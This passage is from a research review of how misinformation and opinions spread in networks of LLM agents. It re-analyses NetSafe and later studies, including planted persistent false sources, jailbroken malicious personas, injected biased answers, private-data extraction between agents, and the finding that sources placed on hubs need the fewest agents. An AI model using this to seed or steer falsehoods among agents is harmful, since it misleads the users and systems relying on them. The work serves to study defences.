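| Averaging (DeGroot) | Degree, for an initial mistake | No effect on the end state if all degrees are equal | No effect on the end state | Carry weight in proportion to degree |
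| Averaging with anchors (Friedkin and Johnsen) | The source's position, and how few others its readers read | Give the source more readers but dilute its message | Slightly weakens the source | Strong as sources if their readers have few other contacts |

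## Do graph measures beat structure labels where both were tested?

In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues computed graph measures for the networks they labelled and concluded that standard measures fail to predict how well a network withstands misinformation. Their printed results don't support this for one measure, the eigenvector centrality of the persistent source. On two of three datasets, it ranked every pair of networks correctly except one pair with equal centrality, but most of that success disappears when their results for other source positions are included.

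### The experiment

Yu and colleagues tested five networks: chain, cycle (a ring), binary tree, star and complete. Each run had six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which was a persistent source in the main experiment. The ordinary agents had instructions to update their answer if they found another agent's reasoning valid, and otherwise to keep it. Yu and colleagues recorded the mean accuracy of the ordinary agents over ten turns, the first of which came before any exchange, and averaged three runs.

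The questions came from three datasets:

- Fact has 153 statements written by GPT-4o. The prompt asked only for true statements, so the right answer should always be "True" and the planted answer "False".
- CSQA has 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions.
- GSMath has 113 school mathematics problems that take several steps.

The next table gives the ordinary agents' percentage accuracy in the last turn with no source, one source and two sources. The "star" is labelled a wheel because its measurements match those of a hub plus a ring.

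| Network | Fact, 0 | Fact, 1 | Fact, 2 | CSQA, 0 | CSQA, 1 | CSQA, 2 | GSMath, 0 | GSMath, 1 | GSMath, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68 | 84.18 | 81.37 | 65.75 | 65.35 | 63.58 | 87.61 | 83.72 | 82.74 |
| Ring | 91.83 | 78.17 | 71.73 | 64.30 | 61.42 | 55.31 | 88.79 | 83.89 | 79.65 |
| Tree | 92.59 | 75.03 | 63.40 | 62.86 | 57.48 | 42.13 | 87.61 | 83.01 | 68.14 |
| Wheel ("star") | 92.92 | 66.80 | 57.03 | 66.67 | 53.54 | 38.98 | 89.38 | 84.78 | 73.23 |
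| Complete | 93.46 | 80.39 | 58.50 | 63.78 | 58.27 | 40.87 | 89.38 | 85.84 | 73.45 |

With one source, the chain did best on Fact and CSQA, and the wheel did worst. Yu and colleagues infer that more connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation, but the complete network, which has every possible link, came second on Fact, third on CSQA and first on GSMath. The tree and the chain both have five links, but the source lowered accuracy on Fact by 17.6 points in the tree and 9.5 points in the chain, compared with the runs without a source.

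The source has five readers in both the wheel and the complete network. In the wheel, each reader hears from three agents, including the source, so a third of its incoming messages come from the source. In the complete network, each reader hears from five, so the source's share is a fifth.

Adding a second source raised that share to two fifths, and the complete network lost most of its advantage. Its accuracy on Fact fell from 80.39% to 58.50%, the largest change of any network, while the chain's accuracy fell by less than three points. With five sources and one ordinary agent, accuracy on GSMath was 44.25%, compared with 89.38% without any source. Having many links seems to protect an agent only while most of the messages it reads are honest.

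Yu and colleagues also claim that larger networks are more vulnerable. They report that as they added ordinary agents, accuracy on Fact fell from 75.03% to 74.88% and then 71.1% in the "star", and went from 78.17% to 83.94% and then 82.57% in the tree. But the two starting values match those of the tree and the ring in the table above, not the wheel and the tree, so the labels may have slipped by one row. Whichever labels are correct, one of the two series ends higher than it began, so the claim about size has little support.

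### Stereotypes and harmful content

Stereotypes hardly spread among the GPT-4o-mini agents. Even with two sources, the lowest final accuracy at judging 103 stereotyped statements was 95.15%, in the tree. In runs with one source, the ordinary agents influenced the source. Its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete network but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

For harmful content, Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo because its safeguards were easier to break. They gave malicious personas to five of the six agents in a complete network and left the sixth as an ordinary agent. An automated toxicity score averaged 0.920 for the five and 0.097 for the ordinary agent. This is a weak test of spread because only the malicious agents were given the harmful request. The ordinary agent was told only to take part in a discussion, and in one printed example it asks what question the group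 is supposed to answer.

The near-immunity to stereotypes also depends on the model. The conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, includes runs with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With one source, Llama's accuracy on stereotypes fell from 96.22% to 69.27% in the chain, from 95.14% to 72.70% in the tree and from 96.22% to 70.30% in the complete network. Yu and colleagues say their other models behaved similarly to GPT-4o-mini, but this result reversed with Llama.

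The source may not have caused all of that fall. Accuracy in the Llama chain dropped by exactly 20 points in the first exchange. If the source was at the end of the chain, as in the main experiment, only one of the five ordinary agents had read it by then. To account for the whole drop, that agent would have had to go from answering every question correctly to answering every question wrongly. Yu and colleagues report no Llama run without a source, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed without one.

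### How the paper tested graph measures

Yu and colleagues compared final accuracy with network efficiency, the source's eigenvector centrality, and their own measure, Attack Path Vulnerability (APV). APV is the share of ordered pairs of agents with a shortest path that includes a link leaving the source. A complete network of six agents has 30 ordered pairs, and only the five that start at the source count, so APV is $5/30=0.167$.

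| Network | Efficiency | Centrality of the source | APV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.580 | 0.232 | 0.167 |
| Ring | 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| Tree | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.567 |
| Wheel | 0.833 | 0.544 | 0.500 |
| Complete | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.167 |

They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and final accuracy with one source. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher measure also has the higher accuracy. With $C$ pairs that agree, $D$ pairs that disagree and $n$ networks, the correlation is

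$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five networks make ten pairs, so one pair that switches from agreeing to disagreeing lowers $\tau$ by 0.2.

The reported correlations for Fact, CSQA and GSMath are −0.20, −0.40 and 0.80 for efficiency (average 0.067), −0.90, −0.90 and 0.10 for centrality (average −0.567), and 0.70, 0.10 and 0.30 for APV (average 0.367). Yu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that APV succeeds and the two standard measures fail. They conclude that only extensive experiments can establish how safe a network is.

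This finding was more prominent in the first version of the paper, from October 2024. In the abstract, Yu and colleagues wrote that their own measures matched the experiments better than traditional ones, and that networks are safer when agents are further from the source on average. In a discussion heading, they wrote the opposite, that a smaller average distance makes a network safer, and cited APV in support. They dropped both statements from the conference version and moved the correlations, unchanged, to an appendix.

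### Recalculating the correlations

Yu and colleagues did not make the calculations in the rest of this section. They use the values printed in the paper's tables.

A more central source should make the other agents less accurate, so a useful measure of its influence should have a strongly negative correlation with accuracy. The averages, however, treat a negative correlation as a failure. Centrality's −0.90 is the strongest negative correlation possible here, because the ring and the complete network tie on centrality, and a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. In the other nine pairs, the network with the more central source ended with lower accuracy on both Fact and CSQA.

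APV also measures the source's influence, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative. Applying the formula to the printed values gives −0.70, −0.50 and −0.30, whereas the printed correlations are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.30. Two of them differ only in sign, but the printed CSQA correlation also has the wrong magnitude.

In the next table, a positive score means networks with higher values of the measure did worse, as expected if the measure captures the spread of a falsehood. The last row is for the anchored averaging model, in which agents give half the weight to their own knowledge and half to their contacts.

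| Predictor | Fact | CSQA | GSMath | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.07 |
| Centrality of the source | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| APV, as printed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| APV, recalculated | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Anchored averaging model | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.33 |

Centrality has a higher average than APV when the signs are aligned, with either APV's printed or recalculated values. So the claim that standard measures fail is wrong for centrality on Fact and CSQA, though it holds for efficiency.

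The averaging model predicts a mean belief in the falsehood of 0.073 for the chain, 0.146 for the ring, 0.166 for the tree, 0.167 for the complete network and 0.250 for the wheel. These predictions order eight of the ten pairs of networks correctly on Fact, nine on CSQA and three on GSMath. The model correctly ranks the wheel last on Fact and CSQA, even though the complete network has more links and the source has five readers in both networks.

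The weight of one half was only an illustration, and it puts the tree and the complete network almost level. Their order reverses if agents give more than about 0.54 of the weight to their contacts. With a weight of 0.9, the model would order nine, ten and four pairs correctly. These counts are not evidence for 0.9, because choosing the weight after seeing the results would make the model look better than it is.

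On GSMath, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between efficiency and accuracy, but more efficient networks also did better when no source was present. Without a source, final accuracy was 87.61% in the chain and the tree, 88.79% in the ring, and 89.38% in the wheel and the complete network. Apart from ties, the networks rank in the same order by efficiency. Agents that hear from more agents probably get more help correcting their arithmetic, which can hide the harm done by a source.

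Subtracting each network's final accuracy with one source from its accuracy with none removes this benefit. On GSMath, the source lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.9 points, which leaves little difference between networks to explain. When these losses replace raw accuracy, centrality scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20, an average of 0.60, while efficiency averages 0.23.

### Each label had one source position

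The measures also show that the source was at the hub. We identified the "star" as a wheel earlier from its efficiency and centrality, and its APV is consistent with that. A source at the hub of a wheel has an APV of 0.500, which is the printed value. At the hub of a plain star, the APV would be 0.833, because every path between two outer agents goes through the hub. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested both shapes, calling them "star-pure" and "star-ring".

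The chain's source had a centrality of 0.232, which places it at one end. A source in second place would have a centrality of 0.418, and one in the middle 0.521. The tree's source was at the root, and the wheel's was at the hub. In the ring and the complete network, all positions are equivalent.

The main comparison therefore varies both the structure label and the source's position. The chain may have done best because a source at its end has one reader and is far from most other agents. In the averaging model, a source anywhere else in the chain would have about as much effect as one at the root of the tree. The wheel may have done worst because its source was at the most influential position.

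The first version of the paper contains some evidence that distance from the source matters. Closing the chain into a ring lets its last agent read the source directly. Yu and colleagues found that this agent's accuracy on Fact was about 10 points lower in the ring than in the chain. But the extra link also gives the source a second reader and brings other agents closer to it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

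The conference version repeats the CSQA test with the source at different positions in three of the networks. The next table adds the centrality of each position. The value for the tree's left child assumes that this child is the branch with two agents below it.

| Network and source position | Centrality | First-turn accuracy | Last-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, end | 0.232 | 64.88 | 65.35 |
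| Chain, second place | 0.418 | 64.50 | 67.50 |
| Tree, root | 0.512 | 63.15 | 57.48 |
| Tree, left child of the root | 0.602 | 62.60 | 58.03 |
| Wheel, hub | 0.544 | 64.09 | 53.54 |
| Wheel, rim | 0.375 | 62.50 | 55.46 |

Moving the source changed final accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points, while the five networks in the main CSQA comparison differed by up to 11.8 points. In the chain and the tree, a source in the more central position did slightly less damage. A source on the rim of the wheel is less central than one in a ring or a complete network, yet the wheel ended with lower accuracy than either.

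Adding these three positions to the original five lowers centrality's score on CSQA from 0.90 to 0.25 and the averaging model's from 0.80 to 0.14. For these eight cases, the structure label predicts accuracy better than the source's centrality does, because the two results for each network are close together and clearly differ from those of other networks. Some property of the whole graph seems to matter, but efficiency does not capture it.

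The position test has weaknesses too. On CSQA, putting a source at the end of the chain lowered the score by only 0.4 points compared with no source, so there was hardly any spread that a change of position could increase. The score with the source in second place was higher than the score with no source, which suggests that differences of about two points can arise by chance. The printed scores of 67.50% and 62.50% also can't come from five agents answering 127 questions in one, two or three runs, so these tests probably used a different set of answers. The Fact dataset would have been a better choice, because the source had much more effect there.

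### How much five networks can establish

Five networks without ties can be ranked in 120 ways. A random ranking has a 2 in 120 (1.7%) chance of being either perfect or exactly reversed. The two-sided chance of a ranking with at most one wrong pair, in either direction, is 10 in 120 (8.3%), so only a perfect or exactly reversed ranking falls below 5%. The averaging model gets nine of the ten pairs right on CSQA and eight on Fact, so it doesn't meet the 5% threshold on either dataset.

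Centrality does pass it on each dataset. Centrality ties one pair, so the chance of getting the other nine pairs all right or all wrong is 4 in 120, or 3.3%. That would be reasonable evidence if someone had chosen this measure and its direction before the experiment, but it is the best of three measures and was reinterpreted after the results were known. The agreement between Fact and CSQA isn't independent confirmation either, because both used the same graphs, source positions and model.

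Small differences between runs could also change the rankings. Yu and colleagues report variances across runs of around $10^{-3}$. If that refers to accuracy as a fraction, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, which is more than the range of final scores on GSMath with one source. On Fact, the gap between the wheel and the other networks is much larger than that, but the gap between the ring and the complete network is not.

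The source did not always persist in the falsehood, although the averaging model assumes that its belief never changes. The first version of the paper reports that in the chain, the ring and the wheel, the source's accuracy on Fact rose by an average of 36.2 points in the second round and settled near 50%, despite its instructions.

### Other models and newer tests

Yu and colleagues repeated the Fact test on all five networks with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. These agents started with 76% to 79% correct and ended far below the 50% that guessing would give:

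| Network | First-turn accuracy | Last-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.96 | 28.57 |
| Tree | 78.49 | 20.02 |
| Complete | 76.98 | 18.87 |
| Ring | 79.25 | 15.09 |
| Wheel | 76.23 | 9.43 |

The chain was again the best and the wheel the worst, but the other three networks changed order. Efficiency scores 0.60, centrality 0.50 and APV 0.30. The averaging model orders eight pairs correctly, the same number as with GPT-4o-mini. Efficiency also does better in the GPT-4o-mini runs with two sources, where it averages 0.47 across the three datasets. Efficiency may matter more when agents yield easily or when there are more sources, but five networks are too few to be sure.

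The conference version also covers three other networks but gives no graph measures for them. On Fact, with one source, a six-agent layered network ended at 85.23%, a six-agent star with two centres at 81.18%, and a nine-agent grid at 85.57%. The two-centre star did 14 points better than the wheel, so hubs alone don't make a network as vulnerable as the wheel.

Newer studies do not agree on how to rank the structure labels. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* found that unsupported claims spread least in a ring, more in a fully connected network, and most in its "scale-free" network, where hubs passed them to many other agents. This ranking resembles the CSQA results of Yu and colleagues, in which the ring did better than the complete network and the wheel did worst.

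*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse order. In three tasks, agents using Qwen and Gemma models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend or will return to hospital. Each task had 1,000 cases, balanced by sex and outcome. The experimenters replaced selected answers with prepared biased ones and counted how many later decisions differed from a run without the replacement. The most decisions changed in chains and rings, and fewer changed in fully connected and mesh networks. In the star, replacing the central agent's answer had more effect than replacing an outer agent's.

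The difference in method may explain why the chain did so badly here and so well in *NetSafe*. After a replaced answer, the agent goes back to answering normally, so there is no persistent source of bias. One biased answer is soon outnumbered in a fully connected network, but in a chain it is most of what the next agent reads. Chataigner and colleagues also average only over agents that the replaced answer could have influenced, and they count any changed decision, whether it became more or less accurate. Some of their models adopted the bias, some changed answers without following it, and some moved away from it. Frequent changes therefore show that a chain is unstable, but not necessarily that it spreads the bias.

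Private information leaks more where standard graph measures predict it will. Liu and colleagues gave one agent a document with invented personal details, and another agent tried to extract them over up to ten rounds. They tested six network shapes with four to six agents and moved both agents around within each shape, so the shape's label did not determine their positions. More details leaked when the network was denser, when the two agents were closer and when the agent with the document was more central. The complete network and the wheel leaked the most, and chains and trees the least, which is consistent with the network efficiency of these shapes.

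A personal detail can leak if each agent along the path repeats it, even if none of them judges whether it is true, so distance is a natural predictor of leaks. With misinformation, agents can reject a false claim and give each other reasons to reject it. This is probably why the complete network was among the worst for privacy but did fairly well against a single source of misinformation.

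## Do diameter, clustering and betweenness matter when the number of links is fixed?

Replacing a chain of six agents with a complete network changes the diameter and clustering, but it also triples the number of links. To isolate the effect of diameter or clustering, an experimenter has to keep the number of links fixed and change only which agents they connect.

The experiments that come closest to this studied opinions, arbitrary conventions and cooperation, so they are only indirect evidence about falsehoods.

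### What still changes when the links are fixed

Even when the number of links is fixed, high clustering tends to lengthen the routes across a network, because fewer links lead outside an agent's contacts. Suppose each of 100 agents has 19 links, so each of an agent's contacts has 18 other links. If clustering is 0.01, almost all 18 lead to agents outside the first agent's contacts. If it is 0.73, about 5 do, and if it is 0.98, fewer than one does on average.

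Mean betweenness can't be separated from distance at all. A shortest path of length $d$ has $d-1$ agents between its ends. Adding these up over all pairs gives, for any connected network of $N$ agents,

$$\bar b=\frac{\bar d-1}{N-2},$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean betweenness and $\bar d$ the mean distance. Two networks of the same size with the same mean distance must have the same mean betweenness. Betweenness adds information only through its distribution, for example if one agent lies on a large share of the routes.

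In small networks, even more measures are correlated. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) examines cooperation in networks of 10 agents with 20 mutual links. At that size, clustering rises with modularity, the extent to which a network divides into separate groups. The paper also reports that holding density fixed removes almost all the signal from any single measure. Some apparent effects of network shape in other experiments may therefore come from the number of links.

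*NetworkGames* (2025), another study of cooperation, does report an effect of network shape. Regular lattices protected clusters of cooperating agents, while the shortcuts in small-world networks let exploitative agents destabilise distant clusters. Rewiring a lattice into a small-world network adds no links, so density probably doesn't explain the difference. But rewiring lowers both clustering and the distance between agents, so we can't tell from this result which of them matters.

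### Ten networks of 100 agents

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared ten 100-agent networks from earlier studies of group problem-solving. Eight have 19 links per agent, arranged to maximise or minimise a chosen measure, and the other two are a complete network and a lattice. They call the five networks with short distances between agents "efficient" or decentralised, and the other five "inefficient" or centralised.

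Before the runs on networks, an experiment measured how a single agent responds to disagreement. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, was told that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question, given the percentage of its ten peers who disagreed, and asked for a final answer. The probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at low disagreement and a steep rise around a threshold.

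On questions about green energy, half of the answers switched when about 74% of peers disagreed, on average. This threshold depended on the kind of question and the agent's starting answer. For questions about values, it was 85% for agents that started with "Yes" and 63% for those that started with "No". For questions about attitudes, it was 63% for "Yes" and 93% for "No". GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on fewer questions, had a threshold of about 40–50%, so a minority of its peers could be enough to change its answer.

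The network runs used only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a single question, whether the agent feels positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call this an intention question when they discuss the networks, but it is one of their attitude questions. The measured thresholds for this question are 55% for switching away from "Yes" and 95% for switching away from "No".

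In each run, 20 randomly placed agents began with the minority answer and 80 with the majority answer. One random agent at a time then reconsidered its answer, until all agents agreed or 25 rounds had passed. Each network had ten runs with each minority answer.

When the minority answered "Yes", all ten networks reached consensus in every run, in about 4 to 5 rounds. The network's shape made no difference because about 80% of a minority agent's contacts disagreed with it, far above the response curve's 55% threshold, so the agent would usually switch at its first turn. If a round is 100 updates, one per agent on average, random selection takes about 3.6 rounds to pick each of the 20 minority agents at least once. Most of the time to consensus was therefore spent waiting for these agents to be selected.

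With a "No" minority, the networks differed sharply:

| Network | Class | Diameter | Closeness | Clustering | Runs that reached consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Efficient | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Highest mean clustering | Inefficient | 7 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Highest variance in constraint | Inefficient | 5 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Highest maximum betweenness | Inefficient | 4 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 40% |
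| Highest mean betweenness | Inefficient | 6 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Lattice | Inefficient | 6 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 100% |

Closeness here is roughly the reciprocal of the mean distance, so a closeness of 0.32 corresponds to a mean distance of about 3.1 steps. Constraint is high when an agent has few contacts or its contacts have close ties to one another. The lattice took 4.8 rounds on average, while the two high-betweenness networks took more than 14 in the runs that succeeded.

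The efficient and inefficient labels don't predict these results. Inefficient networks had success rates from 0% to 100%, and the complete network, the most efficient of all, never reached consensus. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe the lattice, an inefficient network, as "one of the most reliable". All the other inefficient networks did much worse, so at least one efficient network probably did well too.

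Single measures also fail to predict which networks reach consensus. Networks with diameters of 1, 5 and 7 never did, while of the two with a diameter of 6, one did in five of its ten runs and the other in all ten. The lattice and the network with the highest maximum betweenness have the same clustering and similar mean distances (3.1 and 2.7 steps), but one always reached consensus and the other did so in only four of ten runs. If both were equally likely to reach consensus, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The difference between four runs and five, by contrast, could easily be chance.

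A bottleneck could explain the difference. One network has a single agent on as many shortest routes as possible, while the other, a lattice, spreads its routes over many agents. The printed measures aren't enough to test this explanation, because they include only the mean betweenness of each network, which is 0.02 for both.

The lattice may also have had more links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert state that the eight optimised networks have 19 links per agent, but don't give a separate number for the lattice. Its reported clustering of 0.73 matches a ring lattice with 38 links per agent, 19 on each side. A ring lattice with about 19 links per agent would have a clustering of 0.71, but would fit the reported diameter and closeness. If the lattice had 38 links per agent, the extra links could explain its quick consensus.

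The response curve explains the complete network's failure without any graph measure. An agent that answers "No" sees 80 of the 99 others (81%) disagree, which is below the 95% needed to change its answer. An agent that answers "Yes" sees 20% disagree, which is below the 55% needed to change its answer. All agents therefore keep their answers.

The same curve does not explain the lattice, where "No" agents also saw about 80% disagreement on average at the start. The time to consensus suggests that these agents switched to "Yes", because converting the 80 "Yes" agents would have taken about 5 rounds even if each had switched at its first turn, and most had no reason to switch that early. So agents in the lattice probably switched at lower levels of disagreement than the curve predicts. The curve came from prompts that mentioned ten peers, and agents may respond differently to the same percentage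 when they have more contacts.

If "No" had been false, it would have remained in the complete network without spreading and disappeared from the lattice. However, the minority agents could change their answers, unlike a persistent source.

### Conventions among sixteen agents

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used smaller networks and varied whether each agent saw its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Their eight networks each had sixteen agents with three links apiece. In each round, two linked Gemini 2.0 Flash agents each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The experiment had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds for each combination of network and memory length, or 432 runs in total.

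More letters survived to the end in the four networks labelled centralised than in the four labelled decentralised, so the label predicted how divided the agents remained. It predicted how quickly they settled only if one also knew the memory length. The next table shows the mean number of rounds until the number of surviving letters stayed near its final level, which could be more than one letter.

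| Interactions remembered | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that agents in a clustered neighbourhood keep meeting partners who use the same letter, and a longer memory lets that evidence accumulate. A centralised network with long memory therefore settles quickly, but its neighbourhoods often settle on different letters. In a decentralised network, a longer memory keeps more conflicting or outdated encounters.

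Every centralised network has higher clustering and a longer mean distance than any decentralised one, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of clustering and distance. Clustering is between 0.37 and 0.50 in the centralised networks and at most 0.25 in the decentralised ones.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's comparison of agents within the same network is more informative, because these agents all have three links and share a label. With a memory of ten interactions, an agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average matched its partners about 7 percentage points less often. With a memory of two, the difference was about 5 points. The relationship was negative in all eight networks. Agents that bridge two neighbourhoods meet partners with different conventions, and a longer memory holds more of these conflicting interactions.

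Higher clustering went with more success, the opposite of the result for betweenness. Each agent has three contacts, so one more link between those contacts raises its clustering by a third. Each such increase went with about 13 points more success at a memory of ten and 8 points more at a memory of two. The association was positive in all six networks where clustering differs between agents. The betweenness and clustering results may partly overlap, because an agent whose contacts are linked to each other is less likely to be a bridge.

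This is better evidence than the 100-agent runs that betweenness and clustering matter at a fixed degree. The result may also hold for models other than Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did in 94.2%. They did not rerun the full simulations with those models, and small differences in choices could still add up to different group outcomes.

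However, the letter game measured coordination rather than accuracy. An agent that bridges two groups might take longer to settle when it hears a falsehood from one and a correction from the other, but the game doesn't show which it would adopt.

### Persuasion in networks taken from Twitter

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (preprint, August 2026) examines a more realistic exchange, in which agents post, comment, repost and follow one another. Its five networks copy the follow links around five Twitter users, with agents replacing the 18 to 42 accounts in each. The agents discuss 55 policy statements, such as whether voting should be mandatory, over ten rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran every combination twice, for 4,400 runs.

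In half of the runs, the most-followed agent argued for the statement and never changed its position. In the other half, a second persuader argued against it. After each round, the experimenters measured the other agents' opinions using the probabilities the model gave to seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converted these to a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper compares only one whole-network measure, density, with the results. One network has a density of 0.65, and the other four range from 0.10 to 0.26. The next table gives the percentage of agents whose agreement with the statement rose by at least 0.10.

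| Model | One persuader, dense | One persuader, sparser | Two persuaders, dense | Two persuaders, sparser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 |

In all four models, fewer agents moved toward a lone persuader in the dense network than in the sparser ones, but more moved toward that persuader's side when an opponent was present. The paper attributes the result with one persuader to chatter from peers, which drowns out the persuader. This is plausible, since an agent sees at most ten main posts at a time and follows about 19 others on average in the dense network, compared with 2 to 11 in the sparser ones.

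The reversal could come from the agents' starting opinions as well as from density. The experimenters set these opinions from each agent's position in the network, so that agents closer to a lone persuader began in stronger agreement with it. In the dense network, nearly all agents started out agreeing somewhat or strongly, which left many little room to move further. With two persuaders, the starting opinions were centred on neutral. The paper acknowledges that position and starting opinion are tied together, and that its five networks don't vary density and clustering independently. It doesn't test diameter, clustering or betweenness at a fixed number of links.

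When there were two persuaders, the posts that agents read predicted changes in their agreement more consistently. Each additional post from the persuader in favour was associated with a rise in agreement of 0.0025 to 0.0055 at the next measurement, and each one from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. These effects are small, but an agent saw about 50 posts from each side. Posts that reached an agent through a peer usually had a much weaker association. With only one persuader, even direct exposure had almost no association with the next change in opinion.

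The content of the claim also mattered. In a small follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the experimenters kept the network and the agents the same but negated the statement. Opinions then moved in the opposite direction in three of the four combinations of model and number of persuaders. In the main runs with two persuaders, average opinions ended close to the answer the model gave when asked without a network or an assigned opinion.

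## How much depends on where in the network the falsehood starts?

A network's diameter, density and clustering stay the same wherever a falsehood starts, but the agent that starts it may have four contacts or a hundred. In the averaging model with anchors, moving a persistent source from an outer agent of a six-agent star to the hub made the source's effect nearly seven times as large. Yu and colleagues saw differences of only about two percentage points when they moved the source, but their networks had six agents, so no agent could have more than five contacts.

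Position matters much more in experiments on larger networks, at least for conventions. There is weaker evidence that the same is true of falsehoods.

### Persistent sources on hubs and at the edge

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated a naming game in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The game works like Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's letter game, but linked agents choose between two words instead of ten letters, and each agent remembers its last five games. The eleven word pairs, such as "young" and "old", come from a stereotype benchmark.

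Querying a language model for every move would be impractical at this scale, so the agents follow response policies that an earlier study extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each policy is a table of the model's probability of picking each word, given what the agent remembers. An agent remembers up to five games, each with four possible combinations of its own word and its partner's, so there are $1+4+4^2+\dots+4^5=1365$ possible memories. According to Passaro and colleagues, these tables closely reproduce simulations with the live models.

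Passaro and colleagues used 10,000 agents in their experiments with persistent sources. The ordinary agents began with memories only of agreeing on one word, while the sources always used the other word. The researchers chose the sources from the agents with the most links, from those with the fewest, or at random. They counted the critical fraction of sources as reached when the population switched to the sources' word in at least half of 200 runs.

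They compared these placements on two networks, in which agents have between 4 and 100 links. In the heterogeneous network, the share of agents with $k$ links falls as $k^{-2.5}$, which allows large hubs. In the near-homogeneous network, it falls as $k^{-5}$, and 83.6% of agents have four or five links. The next table gives critical fractions across the 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction of change.

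| Position of the sources | Heterogeneous, median | Heterogeneous, mean | Near-homogeneous, median | Near-homogeneous, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Random | 16.0% | 21.1% | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| Low-degree agents | 34.9% | 36.6% | 15.4% | 21.3% |

On the heterogeneous network, an attacker who controls the hubs typically needs about a sixth as many sources as one who controls random agents, and about a thirteenth as many as one who controls low-degree agents. Counting ties as agreement, the order of the three placements was the same in every condition on both networks. As expected, the gap between hubs and low-degree agents was wider on the heterogeneous network in 83 of 86 comparisons.

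The ranking of starting positions is more reliable than the percentage of agents each one requires. An attacker needs the fewest sources when they start at the hubs, but how many depends mostly on the model and the word. For three of QwQ-32B's word pairs, one word was so entrenched that sources had to make up 97.7% of the heterogeneous network to overturn it, even when they took the hubs first. With Llama, between 1 and 32 sources among 10,000 agents were enough to overturn the less preferred word in six pairs.

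### Do hubs persuade better or just take part more often?

For each game, the simulation picks a random link, and the two agents it connects play. An agent with 50 links therefore plays ten times as often as an agent with five. A source on a hub could be influential because of its position or simply because it plays more games.

Passaro and colleagues don't separate these explanations in the experiments with sources, but the degrees they report allow a rough check. It uses the sources' share of link ends instead of their share of agents. Each link has two ends, so this share equals the sources' share of all places in the games.

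On the heterogeneous network, the 2.5% of agents with the most links average 54.81 links each, while the average over all agents is 8.64. These hubs therefore hold

$$\frac{0.025\times 54.81}{8.64}\approx 16\%$$

of the link ends. The median critical fraction for hubs is 2.6%, so sources on hubs need about 16% of the link ends. Random sources hold link ends in proportion to their number, which is also 16%. The 34.9% of agents with the fewest links have only four or five each, and together they hold between 16% and 17%.

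The three placements therefore need very different numbers of sources but almost the same share of the games. On the near-homogeneous network, the same calculation from the stated degree distribution gives a share of about 13% for all three.

The result makes sense if an agent responds to how often it meets the rival word. In a randomly connected network, the chance that an agent's next partner is a source equals the sources' share of link ends. At the median, the heterogeneous network flips when about one partner in six is a source, whether the sources are a few hubs or many low-degree agents. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang use a similar quantity in a model of question answering, where an agent's influence on the others is proportional to the number of agents that read it.

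The match is not exact for every word pair. For QwQ-32B's pair "wife" and "husband", the critical fractions in the easier direction on the heterogeneous network are 7.0% for hubs, 21.8% for random agents and 39.0% for low-degree agents. These correspond to about 29%, 22% and 19% of the link ends, so a source on a hub was less effective per game than one on a low-degree agent.

Message volume therefore seems to explain most of the hubs' advantage in this experiment. Hubs are still just as risky, because in many systems an agent with more readers automatically has more of its messages read. But limiting how often a hub can speak should reduce its advantage even if it keeps all its links.

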